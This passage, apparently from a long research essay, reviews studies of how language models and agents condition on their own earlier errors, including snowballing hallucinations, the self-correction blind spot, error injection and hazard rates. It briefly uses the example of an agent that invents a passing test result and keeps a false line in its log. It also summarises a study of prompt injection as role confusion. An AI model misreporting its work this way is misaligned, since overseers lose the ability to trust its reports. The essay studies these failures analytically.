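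Both groups tested what causes a model to imitate false examples by removing parts of the model, and the imitation weakened. However, the experimenters supplied those examples in the prompt as demonstrations of the task, whereas an agent that has written "41 tests passed" is reading its own log. The same heads are plausibly at work there, but neither study tested this.

### Snowballing hallucinations

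Researchers knew before the recent work on agents that one false statement can lead a model to make others. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote 1,500 yes/no questions for ChatGPT and GPT-4, asking whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, or whether a series of flights connects two cities. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and justified it afterwards. For example, GPT-4 stated that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685.

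Accuracy was only 40% for ChatGPT and 17% for GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues then asked each model, in a new session, about the false claims in its own justifications, for instance whether 13 is a factor of 9,677. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 87%. Most of the false claims therefore did not come simply from a lack of knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model giving its answer before its reasons. A model of this type cannot test whether a large number is prime in the single step that produces its first word, so that word is partly a guess. Once it has written "no", a coherent continuation needs a reason, and the model supplies one. When the researchers asked the models to think step by step first, wrong answers fell sharply. But a mistake in the reasoning could start the same process, and in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still failed, it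 made a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

The follow-up question was easier than the original because the model only had to check one named factor. Every claim in the follow-up was also false, so a general tendency to answer "no" would have raised the scores. Recognising a false claim in isolation does not prove that the model made the claim to stay consistent with its first word. Zhang and colleagues present that explanation as a hypothesis, and they could not inspect the internals of either model.

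Later work has offered more detailed explanations. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) treats snowballing as a matter of association: a false premise in the text strengthens the connection to a false answer, as a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, followed the process word by word in long factual answers, by comparing the model with a stronger one. For each possible next token x (a word or part of a word), the disagreement between them is

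δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the probability that the model gives the token and p_O the probability that the stronger model gives it. The average of δ² splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

The first part is the typical gap between the models. The second, which Chakrabarti calls risk, is how much that gap varies from one candidate token to another. Any variable can be split this way, so the evidence comes from how the parts behave. When the model begins a false claim, the gap, the risk and the model's own uncertainty all jump. The uncertainty then halves in less than one token, but the gap and the risk take three to five. The model therefore becomes confident again while its predictions still differ from the stronger model's.

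Chakrabarti also intervened at points of strong disagreement, making the model less likely to choose tokens with an unusual gap while keeping the average gap the same. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. Intervening only between one false claim and the start of the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims.

This is better evidence of a causal chain than a separate quiz, because the method intervenes after the first false claim and later errors decrease. But the method consults a stronger model while generating the text, so some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge. The preprint has a single author at a private company and needs replication. An effect with a half-life of a few tokens cannot by itself explain why an agent still relies on a false test result thousands of tokens later. For that to happen,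 the false line has to influence the model each time it rereads the record.

### Does it matter who wrote the text?

A model could discount its own inventions if it could tell them from real results. Experiments suggest that a text's apparent source does affect how a model treats it, but often in the wrong direction.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave models the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained the question and a wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model wrote a reply. In the other, the wrong answer stood at the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui used trivial questions like this one as well as multi-step mathematics, and defined the self-correction blind spot as

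1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that reached the right answer in 80% of cases when the error was in the user's message, but in only 28% when it was in the model's own reply, would have a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop in its accuracy. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. These models could correct the error, since they did so when it came from the user.

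The 64.5% figure was measured on planted errors, and Tsui warns against reading it as the rate at which models fail to correct themselves in use. He also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he presented these as the user's errors, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models could therefore have caught at least that share in their own output, though the rest may have been beyond their ability.

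Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that rarely shows writers correcting themselves. In the conversation datasets commonly used to train models that answer directly, the median example contains no word such as "wait" or "hold on". When he trained one small model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average across the models. This fits his finding that reasoning models have little or no blind spot.

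He also looked inside two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their internal activity differed consistently depending on whether the error was in the user's message or the model's reply. When he shifted the activity towards the pattern for errors in the user's message, the models corrected more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity in this direction, so it must work in some other way. These explanations have passed direct tests, at least in small models and mostly on mathematics. Other explanations are still proposals. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) offers a formal model of why the blind spot arises, and *Cross-Context Review* (2026) hypothesises that a review in a new session avoids it, but does not measure the blind spot itself.

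In Tsui's comparison, the error moves from the user's role to the model's, and at the same time the model goes from starting a new reply to continuing one. Tsui therefore makes a claim only about conversational role, not authorship. The difference between starting and continuing a reply matters for agents because by step 12, the tax agent's false line from step 7 is in an earlier turn that the agent has finished writing.

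In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They placed a wrong answer in the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, and then had the model answer the question again. The wrong answers lowered performance, and models tended to repeat them.

So an error can still mislead a model when it is attributed to the user. A user who writes "I think the correct answer is" invites agreement, which may explain part of the difference from Tsui's results. The problems also differed. For one of the coding tests, Nam and colleagues chose problems that each model had failed at first, so the model may have had no right answer to return to. On the multiple-choice questions, they picked the wrong answers at random, and even answers that the model was unlikely to give itself could mislead it.

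The model writes a fabricated observation itself, but the text looks like a tool's output, which makes its source harder to identify. Chat systems attach a role marker to each piece of text to show whether it comes from the user, the model or a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined whether models rely on these markers. They put the same passages of ordinary web text under each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the markers.

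Ye and colleagues then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening that included the model's private reasoning. With the correct markers, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% when they removed all the markers and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as the user's text. The wording had the same internal effect as the marker, and it determined that effect when the two conflicted. Tests on other models and other roles gave similar results.

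This result may be compatible with Tsui's, even though Tsui's models reacted strongly to a change of role. A model could easily use the marker when the wording gives no hint and go by the wording when it does. Tsui kept the wording the same in both versions, so role and position were the only cues left, whereas Ye and colleagues made the wording conflict with the marker.

If that holds for agents, a model may treat "41 tests passed, 0 failed" as tool output just because it is written like tool output, even in a program such as Codex that keeps tool output separate from the model's own text. The separation would then help a human reader of the log more than it helps the model. This is an extrapolation, since Ye and colleagues studied text that someone else had placed in the conversation to mislead the model, not results that an agent had invented.

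An experimenter could test whether wording or the role marker determines how much an agent relies on a false test result by using four versions of the same result. Two would appear in the model's own turn and two in a tool's reply, and each pair would have one version formatted as terminal output and one written in plain prose. If wording determines reliance, the agent should rely on the terminal version about equally in both places. If the role marker does, the agent's reliance should depend more on whether the result appears in the tool's reply than on how it is written.

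## How much do past errors raise the rate of new ones?

To tell whether an agent's errors cause more errors, we need to know how often it would fail if its past errors had no effect. The simplest baseline is an agent that is equally reliable at every step, whatever its record contains.

### Constant reliability

With a step accuracy of p, such an agent completes H steps without an error with probability pᴴ. Setting this equal to a chosen level s and solving for H gives the horizon length, H = ln(s) / ln(p). For a 50% level and a step accuracy of 99%, the horizon is 69 steps. Since ln(0.5) is about −0.69, and ln(p) is almost exactly −(1 − p) when p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising the required level s shortens the horizon a great deal. An agent with a step accuracy of 99.9% that has to finish without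 an error in 99% of its runs can take only 10 steps.

Long successful runs are consistent with the formula. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model working through MD5, a standard algorithm for computing a file's checksum, in a chain of 196 dependent tool calls, and presents the result as evidence against pessimism about compounding and self-conditioning. By the formula, a model needs a step accuracy of 99.65% for an even chance of completing 196 steps. If a model completes them, its step accuracy p was probably about that high, but the run doesn't show what would have happened after an error.

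The formula's assumption that agents never correct themselves is false. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports on 727 agent runs that contained at least one error. The agent completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where it recovered from every error, 18.0% of those where it recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those where it recovered from none. These are associations, and easier tasks probably allow both more recoveries and more completions. Still, an agent that can repair its mistakes will be able to complete longer tasks than the formula predicts from its step accuracy.

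### The running-sum task

Sinha and colleagues designed the running-sum task so that a model could fail only by carrying out the steps badly. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn gives the model the word to look up, and the model has to write only the new total.

Researchers ran seven open models 100 times each: four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All except the two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the share of runs without any error then fell quickly. Even for Qwen3-32B, which did best, it fell below 50% within 15 turns. An agent with constant reliability would show the same drop if its step accuracy were only about 95.5%.

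Self-conditioning cannot have caused this fall. A run counts as error-free only until its first error, and before then its record contains no errors for the model to condition on. Half of Qwen3-32B's runs made their first error within 15 turns, so something other than past errors must have caused those first errors.

Part of the explanation may be that the first turn is easier than the rest. The total starts at zero, so the model only has to copy the number it looked up. From the second turn on, it also has to add, and the total soon reaches three digits. First-turn accuracy therefore overstates the model's reliability on a typical step.

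The evidence for self-conditioning comes from turn accuracy, which includes turns after an error. Turn accuracy also declined as the runs went on, but in an ordinary run the context gets longer and contains more errors at the same time, so either or both could explain the decline.

### The injection test

By rewriting the model's past answers, Sinha and colleagues could measure the effects of length and of past errors separately. Let A₁ be the accuracy at turn 1, and A(r) the accuracy at turn 100 when a share r of the earlier answers is wrong. A healed history has r = 0. The decline then has two parts:

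effect of length = A₁ − A(0)

effect of past errors = A(0) − A(r)

When Qwen3 and Gemma3 models answered directly, their accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, even if every earlier answer in the history was correct. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. In non-reasoning models with more than 200 billion parameters, the effect of length had almost disappeared at turn 100, but the effect of past errors remained. This makes it unlikely that past errors do harm only by making a long context harder to read.

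The test shows that the effect exists in these models, but it does not give a general figure for how much each additional error lowers accuracy. Sinha and colleagues plot accuracy against the induced error rate without fitting a formula to the results. The first wrong answer may lower accuracy by a different amount than the fiftieth. If one in a hundred results in an agent's log is false, that error rate may be far too low for the effect to be large.

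Turn accuracy judges each answer against the previous total in the record, even if that total is wrong, so a model that went back over all the words and wrote the true total would get no credit for that turn. This probably made little difference, because models that answer directly could hardly have recomputed the total. In a separate test, even large ones could not reliably add more than six numbers in a single turn.

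In the ordinary runs, where the model wrote its own history, part of the decline in accuracy could come from repeated formatting errors rather than worse arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it broke the required format, which happened in roughly 10% of cases overall and more often with Qwen3-8B. That model tended to write the whole sum, such as "39 + 51 = 90", in the space for the answer. A model may well copy a bad format from its own earlier turns. In the injection test, the planted answers all had the correct format, so the model had no bad format to copy from them.

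The test also differs from an agent's work, which limits what we can infer from it about made-up results. Sinha and colleagues describe good performance on the task as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, where the steps vary in difficulty and several plans may be correct. The main result concerns models that answer without reasoning first. Wrong answers in the record did not lower the accuracy of Qwen3 models on the same test when reasoning was switched on.

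The planted errors also differ from invented test results because the context contradicts a wrong total but usually contains nothing that contradicts an invented result. The lack of contradiction could make an agent more likely to rely on the invented result, but it could also weaken self-conditioning, since the record does not look like the work of someone who makes mistakes. We cannot determine from the running-sum task which of these happens.

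### Looking up, adding and keeping a total

Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up a number or add two numbers supplied in the message, neither of which involves a running total. When the models received each number directly and added it to their own previous total, accuracy declined slowly, and much less than in the full task.

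They conclude that the main difficulty is managing the state, which means looking up a number while keeping the total up to date. The decomposition does not show whether self-conditioning requires a running total, because models made too few mistakes in lookup and addition to condition on. Testing this would require planting wrong answers in the lookup task, where each answer is independent of the last, and seeing whether new lookups got worse.

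Keeping a value up to date is not always hard. Qwen3-8B, which soon fails at the running sum, never miscounted in the unaltered version of Serval's ledger task. Serval considers the two results consistent, because the sum needs a lookup and a two-digit addition at each turn, while the counter only needs 1 added. The model could produce the next count by continuing a familiar sequence.

Whether the model writes the value down may also matter. Serval's model wrote the counter on every line. Serval points out that the model in the MD5 experiment made mistakes about which round of the calculation it was on, which it had to infer rather than read from its previous line.

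### Rising error rates without past errors

An agent's error rate can also rise during a run while its record is still clean. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that the chance of an error grows steadily with the number of steps:

ε(d) = ε₀ + γ · d / L

Here ε₀ is the initial error rate, d the number of steps so far, L the number of steps over which the model can still make good use of its earlier text, and γ the strength of the effect. The probability of a clean run of m steps is then at most

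exp(−m · ε₀ − γ · m(m + 1) / (2L))

With the values used for GPT-4o, the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The 50% horizon, the number of steps after which the chance of having made no errors falls to 50%, is then 22 steps, compared with 34 if the error rate stayed at 2%.

One test of whether past errors raise the rate of new ones used puzzles in which a model has to rearrange a sequence using a fixed set of moves. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. If its error rate per move had stayed constant at the level implied by the 10-move puzzles, it would have solved 47% at 30 moves and 29% at 50, so its success rate fell faster than a constant error rate would produce.

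However, Guo and colleagues use the length of the shortest solution as a stand-in for the model's position in its reasoning, and a puzzle that needs 30 moves is harder to plan as well as longer to carry out. They attribute the rising error rate to the model's attention, the mechanism by which it retrieves earlier text, becoming more diffuse as the text grows. The increase in diffuseness they measured accounts for only about 11% of the rise their formula requires, and they did not measure the rest separately.

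*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes a similar explanation, that models go wrong when attention has to pick out the right item among many similar ones. The running-sum prompt contains 100 five-letter words and a growing column of totals, so imprecise attention could explain why accuracy falls with length on a healed history. It does not explain why a history with wrong totals does more harm than an equally long one with correct totals. Guo and colleagues also found that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely, so the two accounts are compatible.

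In Serval's ledger task, Qwen3-8B became more likely to make one kind of error later in the run, even when it had made no earlier errors of that kind. The model had to report whenever a four-character code had appeared before. For these reports, the hazard (the probability of an error at a given step when there has been none before it) rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards.

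The task had changed by then, because some codes now repeated after 150 or 300 steps, and the model often missed them. It didn't get worse at spotting codes that repeated after 5 or 40 steps, missing 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. But it falsely reported new codes as repeats 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first, perhaps because it had more codes to confuse them with. Some of those false reports may also have encouraged others, since the 39 include errors made after the first error. The experiment was not designed to separate these causes.

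### What measures of perfect runs miss

If a benchmark records only whether a run contained any error, its results can be used to calculate a horizon length but not to detect self-conditioning.

Suppose one agent makes an error on 1% of steps while its record is clean, and on 5% of steps once the record contains an error. A second agent makes an error on 1% of steps throughout. The two agents have the same error rate until their first error, so each completes 100 steps without an error in 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰), and each has a 50% horizon of 69 steps.

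The number of errors is different. The steady agent makes 1.0 error on average in 100 steps. The self-conditioning agent's record is still clean at step t with probability 0.99ᵗ⁻¹, so its chance of an error at that step is

0.01 · 0.99ᵗ⁻¹ + 0.05 · (1 − 0.99ᵗ⁻¹) = 0.05 − 0.04 · 0.99ᵗ⁻¹

Adding this up over 100 steps gives 5 − 4 · (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 2.5 errors.

| Over 100 steps | Steady agent | Self-conditioning agent |
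|---|---|---|
| Chance of a run without errors | 37% | 37% |
| Average number of errors | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Average number of errors in runs that have any | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Error rate at step 100 | 1% | 3.5% |

Self-conditioning begins after the first error, when the run already counts as a failure in a measure of perfect runs. Removing it from the second agent would therefore leave that agent's 50% horizon unchanged. It would still reduce later errors in the runs that go wrong, which matters when the agent can repair its mistakes or when someone else has to fix them.

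Measuring the error rate at each step is better, but without a comparison like the injection test, the rise in the last row could also come from length or from harder steps later in the task.

### Toby Ord and the constant hazard

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant error rate could also explain results from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR ran agents on 170 tasks, including software engineering and cybersecurity, and rated each task by the time it takes a skilled person. Under a constant hazard, an agent would have the same chance of failing in every minute of that human working time.

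Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes a day's work in 50% of attempts completes two days' work in 25%. This is the pᵗ formula with human minutes in place of steps. Under it, an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR estimated 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

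Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned this account in February 2026, after another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. In this curve, the Weibull distribution, the probability of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−(t / λ)ᵏ)

where λ sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises with the length of the task if k is greater than 1, and falls if k is less than 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and mostly around 0.6. For people, k was about 0.37. The following success rates follow from the formula for three agents with the same 50% horizon:

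| Length of the task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | Human (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

If past errors made new ones more likely in METR's tasks, we might expect the hazard to rise, but the estimates suggest it falls. This is weak evidence against self-conditioning, because METR's curve compares short tasks with long ones rather than following an agent through a task, and it is based only on whether the agent succeeded in the end. An agent that made ten more errors after a fatal one would be counted the same as an agent that made no more.

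A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also make a constant hazard look like a falling one, as Ord noted in his original paper. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 4 hours. The agent then succeeds on 45% of tasks that take a person one hour. If the hazard were the same for all tasks, the agent would succeed on 20% of two-hour tasks. It actually succeeds on 36%, because nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easier half.

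The shape of the curve is also uncertain. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time is twenty times longer on METR's curve than on the Weibull. Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible, but accepts that the data are not enough to decide between them.

### Errors that agents make themselves

The link between one error and the next is much stronger in records of real agents than in the invented example with rates of 1% and 5%. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 agent runs, with labels for every step in the software engineering and command-line tasks. They counted a step as an error if the agent made a decision that was wrong on the evidence it had at the time and that led away from any solution. In the software tasks, 40.4%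 of steps after an error were also errors, compared with 3.0% of steps after a correct one. In the command-line tasks, it was 58.1% compared with 5.3%. An error was 11 to 14 times as likely after another error as after a correct step.

This ratio includes errors that follow from earlier ones, so it does not measure self-conditioning. For example, an agent that has settled on the wrong folder may write six files there, one per step. Rahman and colleagues found that invalid actions were the most common mistakes, and that most of them resulted from an earlier fault in reasoning or planning.

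The ratio also reflects differences between tasks. Suppose an agent gets half of the steps wrong on the hardest 5% of tasks and 2% wrong on the rest, and that no error influences another. If we pool all the steps, an error follows 29% of the errors but only 3.3% of the correct steps, a ratio of nine. Errors cluster in the hard tasks, so a step that follows an error is more likely to be from a hard task.

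The same problem affects a comparison from the coding agent SWE-agent, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The agent's file edits succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may have confused the agent, or the file may simply have been hard to edit. Wang and colleagues name task difficulty as a confounder.

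*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) examines long answers whose many items a program can check. In most of its tasks, an item was less likely to be correct when more of the earlier items in the same answer were wrong. The link was weaker for code and stronger for the Kronecker product, an operation that combines two matrices. Asking the models to reason step by step did not change the pattern. The models made these errors themselves, so the result is closer to normal use than the injection test is. But an answer with many early mistakes is also more likely to belong to a hard question, and the comparison does not control for difficulty.

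Experiments with newer models mostly use tasks other than the running sum. Nam and colleagues, whose models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026, had models attempt each problem 50 times, with and without earlier wrong answers in the conversation. Across problems, the two success rates were only weakly related. Models often failed after seeing wrong answers, even on problems they had solved reliably from a clean start. In the invented example, the agent's 1% error rate on a clean record may be of little use for predicting its rate after an error, so experimenters have to measure the second rate directly.

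### When the error is also in the world

An experimenter could also correct a real agent's own error in its record. But Pakhomov and colleagues point out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from histories without an environment, and their experiment shows why that matters.

In one experiment, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each square and committing it. Researchers stopped agents at 319 points where the grid held a wrong value the agent had committed. They then changed the record so that the agent appeared to have committed the correct value, but left the wrong one in the grid. Two models from 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, continued from there and got 44% of the next few squares right, compared with 50% when the record still showed the error.

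Under self-conditioning, removing an error from the record should by itself improve results, but the edit also hid unfinished work. In 272 of the 319 cases, the wrong value was in a square that counted toward the model's score, and a model that reads the square as correctly filled has little reason to return to it. Pakhomov and colleagues consider this explanation possible but not settled. The two versions also differ in other ways, and many runs reached the 24-step limit.

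In the running-sum task, the total exists only in the text, so correcting the record also corrects the state that the model has to update. An agent that edits files or databases also leaves its errors in them. If someone rewrote step 6 of the tax agent's log to show a correct tax function, the billing program would still contain the faulty one, and the agent would have lost the only line that could have helped it find the fault.

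## Does a false value persist until something corrects it?

An agent can carry an old error forward without making new ones, and turn accuracy, the main measure of self-conditioning, doesn't count the carried error. Sinha and colleagues define turn accuracy as the share of turns on which the model correctly updates its previous total, even if that total was false. Suppose a model keeps a running sum for 100 turns, adds 10 too much at turn 20 and makes no other mistake. Its turn accuracy is 99%, but 81 of its 100 totals are wrong, including the last. If the model corrected the total at turn 60, its turn accuracy would fall to 98%, because the change from the previous total would not match the number it was supposed to add on that turn.

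How long a false value lasts depends partly on the task. In a running total, such as a file count or an account balance, an excess of 10 remains until the model corrects it or makes a second mistake that cancels it. If the model is tracking the highest number so far and its figure is too low, the error disappears as soon as a number above the true maximum arrives.

### The altered counter

The most direct test is Serval's ledger task. Each message contained a record with a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random token. The model, Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, had to reply with one line that began with the number of records so far, usually followed by the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the token. Its own replies stayed in the context, right or wrong. Nobody told it the count, yet Serval found no counting errors in the unaltered runs on either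 of two machines.

Serval made one past counter value ten too high after the model had reached roughly step 100. About a hundred correct lines still preceded the altered one, so the jump was visible in the record. All 20 runs still continued from the false number. With only 20 runs, the result is compatible with a true rate as low as 83%.

In a parallel set of runs with the same alteration, Serval put a short reminder of the true count before every later message. All 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps, with a median of one. The false line was still in the record, but the model followed the reminder. The reminder called its number the "last valid counter" and was close to the new message, and either feature may have helped. Because the reminder appeared at every step, these runs do not show that one correction is enough. In a later experiment, the effect of a single reminder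 did not reliably last.

Serval notes that the task told the model to carry the previous value forward, so the model was partly following instructions when it continued from the altered line. The model may have treated its last number as authoritative, applied a rule of "previous plus one", or continued a familiar pattern, and all three would produce the same output. He had predicted the result and called it "pattern continuation", but now says that the name implies more than the result shows. The experiment also tested only one small model on a counter that goes up by 1, which is about the easiest value to carry forward.

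### One slip in 196 tool calls

Serval planted the false value himself. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* provides evidence about slips that a model made on its own. Dheeraj Pai and Lu Xian, of the company LeanMCP, had gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, compute MD5 checksums through tool calls. MD5 keeps four numbers, a, b, c and d, and changes them over 64 rounds. In each round, the model calls one tool for the round's constants, a second for a function of b, c and d, and a third that mixes the results into a new value for b. The model then has to move the four numbers along itself:

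(a, b, c, d) ← (d, new b, b, c)

Two calls to set up and two to finish bring the total to 196. The tools always do the arithmetic correctly, so a wrong checksum means the model put a number in the wrong place, skipped a call or repeated one.

The correct sequence of calls is known in advance, so Pai and Xian could compare each run with it. In the failed runs, the inputs were correct up to some call and wrong from there on. To separate the first error from its consequences, they put only that error into an ordinary MD5 program and calculated the resulting checksum. They report that each failed run had a single originating error, most often a mistake in carrying the numbers forward. Seven long runs also skipped rounds 40 to 47, and none of them succeeded.

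Errors spread more widely here than in a running sum. A wrong b makes the new b wrong in the same round, and the model then carries both. After three or four rounds, all four numbers are normally wrong, but they don't look suspicious because correct MD5 values look random too. Each later tool result is a real observation, correctly computed from the inputs the model supplied, but no longer part of the right checksum. Calling the tool again with the same inputs would return the same number.

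The experiment also separates these state errors from arithmetic errors. In one version, Pai and Xian replaced the tools with a second copy of the model, which did each calculation three times and returned the majority answer. Arithmetic errors were rare, and voting removed almost all of them. Even when a program corrected every wrong arithmetic result, the runs in which the main model had misplaced a number still failed.

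The success rate is uncertain. With one provider, 34 runs produced a checksum, and 21 of those checksums were correct. Another 71 runs produced none, but some of these were development runs that the researchers had aborted. Pai and Xian describe the counts as provisional.

Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, make a similar distinction in tasks where each step combines a new number with earlier results. They separate three kinds of error: the model miscalculates from correct inputs, lacks a result it needs, or reuses an earlier wrong result. In one 64-step run of sums, 19 wrong answers came from a missing input, 26 from correctly adding a wrong earlier result, and none from a fresh miscalculation.

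The 19 answers with a missing input resemble invented values, because the model submitted them without a number it needed. Later steps built on such answers. The model may have guessed the number or left it out of the sum. The number was missing because the experimenters had limited what the model could see, and these results come from a single run.

In a separate recall task, Mehrotra and colleagues gave the missing result back to the model. Accuracy on the affected steps rose to 100%, compared with 0% when they supplied an irrelevant value of the same length. Like Serval's reminder, this shows that models use the right value when they are given it. Supplying that value does not correct results the model has already derived from a wrong one, since each of those needs recomputing.

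Rebuilding a lost value can also take several steps. In 88 tests, a model had to choose which earlier results to read so that a program could recompute the lost value. It succeeded in 69 and stopped too early in the other 19.

### When the correction is less explicit

Serval's reminder stated the exact quantity that was wrong. In practice, an agent is more likely to receive an observation that conflicts with a false claim but doesn't mention it, so the agent has to notice the conflict itself.

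Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, studied agents that work from a short written memory instead of the full record. After every action, a model rewrites the memory:

pₜ = f(g, pₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here g is the current subtask, pₜ₋₁ the old memory, aₜ₋₁ the last action and oₜ the new observation. Because the old memory is an input to the new one, a false claim can survive simply by being copied forward. If the memory wrongly records that a preparatory step is complete, and the next few observations are unrelated to that step, they give the rewriting model no evidence against the claim.

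A false claim can persist even when observations contradict it. Choi and colleagues found one such claim when they followed individual claims through a single run. One run is not enough to tell how common this is, but it suggests that agents may not always recover as quickly as Serval's model did. His model received the right number in the form it needed, whereas an agent with a written memory has to recognise that an observation bears on an old sentence and then rewrite that sentence.

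Choi and colleagues also distinguish a false claim that persists from one that returns after the agent has corrected it and one that drops out of the memory without being corrected. A dropped claim looks corrected to someone who reads only the latest memory. But a memory that drops old sentences can also lose true ones that a later step may need.

In the larger collection of real runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, the agent still solved the task after its first mistake in 30.5% of runs, and it never detected the error in 38.5%. These figures cover bad decisions of any kind, including wrong commands as well as false values. A false statement may also remain in the record of a run that solved the task.

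Agents in software projects often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to rich feedback from the environment. Agents on command-line tasks noticed their errors but, without such feedback, stayed stuck.

### Giving the same wrong answer again

A model continuing a count has some reason to rely on its last line, but it has less reason to rely on an earlier answer when it receives the whole question again and could solve it from the beginning. Nam and colleagues tested the second case in *Pigeonholing*. The user repeats the question without commenting on the assistant's planted wrong answer, and this exchange appears up to ten times before the model writes its own reply.

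One set of questions consisted of 43 problems about intersecting and rotated shapes. The planted answer was normally the mistake that the model made most often when it attempted the problem in other sessions. If the model had always been right, the researchers planted a random number. After two planted answers, accuracy fell by 37% on average across three models, but the average conceals large differences:

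| Model | Accuracy with a clean record | After two wrong answers | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 6% |

The 37% is the mean of the relative falls. In percentage points, the mean fall is about 20, and Claude lost only 5.

On coding problems, five earlier wrong programs lowered accuracy by 36% on average. This figure does not describe coding tasks in general, because each model was tested on 50 problems it had at first failed. Its accuracy therefore started low, and solving a few more or fewer problems could change the percentage considerably.

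The researchers tested three small open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions and found that accuracy fell further as the wrong answer appeared more often. Gemma-2-2B's average accuracy fell from 41% to 24% after one wrong answer and to 16% after five. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 58%, 48% and 38%, and for Qwen3-4B they were 65%, 59% and 49%. A single wrong answer caused between 40% and 67% of the drop in accuracy that five caused, which matters for agents because an invented result may appear in the record only once.

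The fall in accuracy also varied with the questions. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-4B scored 97% with a clean record and 95% after five wrong answers. On GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 41% to 15%. This suggests that a model is harder to mislead about things it knows well, but the pattern is weaker for individual problems. On the shape problems, the correlation between accuracy with and without the wrong answers was 0.73 for Gemini and 0.52 for Claude, but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1.

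Accuracy could have fallen because the models copied the planted answer or because it confused them. To tell which, Nam and colleagues counted how many of the wrong choices on GPQA Diamond matched the planted answer. Each question has three wrong options, and the planted one was chosen at random, so a model that ignored it would match it in about a third of its errors. Across seven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the share was 45% to 87% after two repeats and 75% to 99% after ten. Copying therefore explains many of the errors, and most of them after ten repeats.

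### Why agreement is a poor warning

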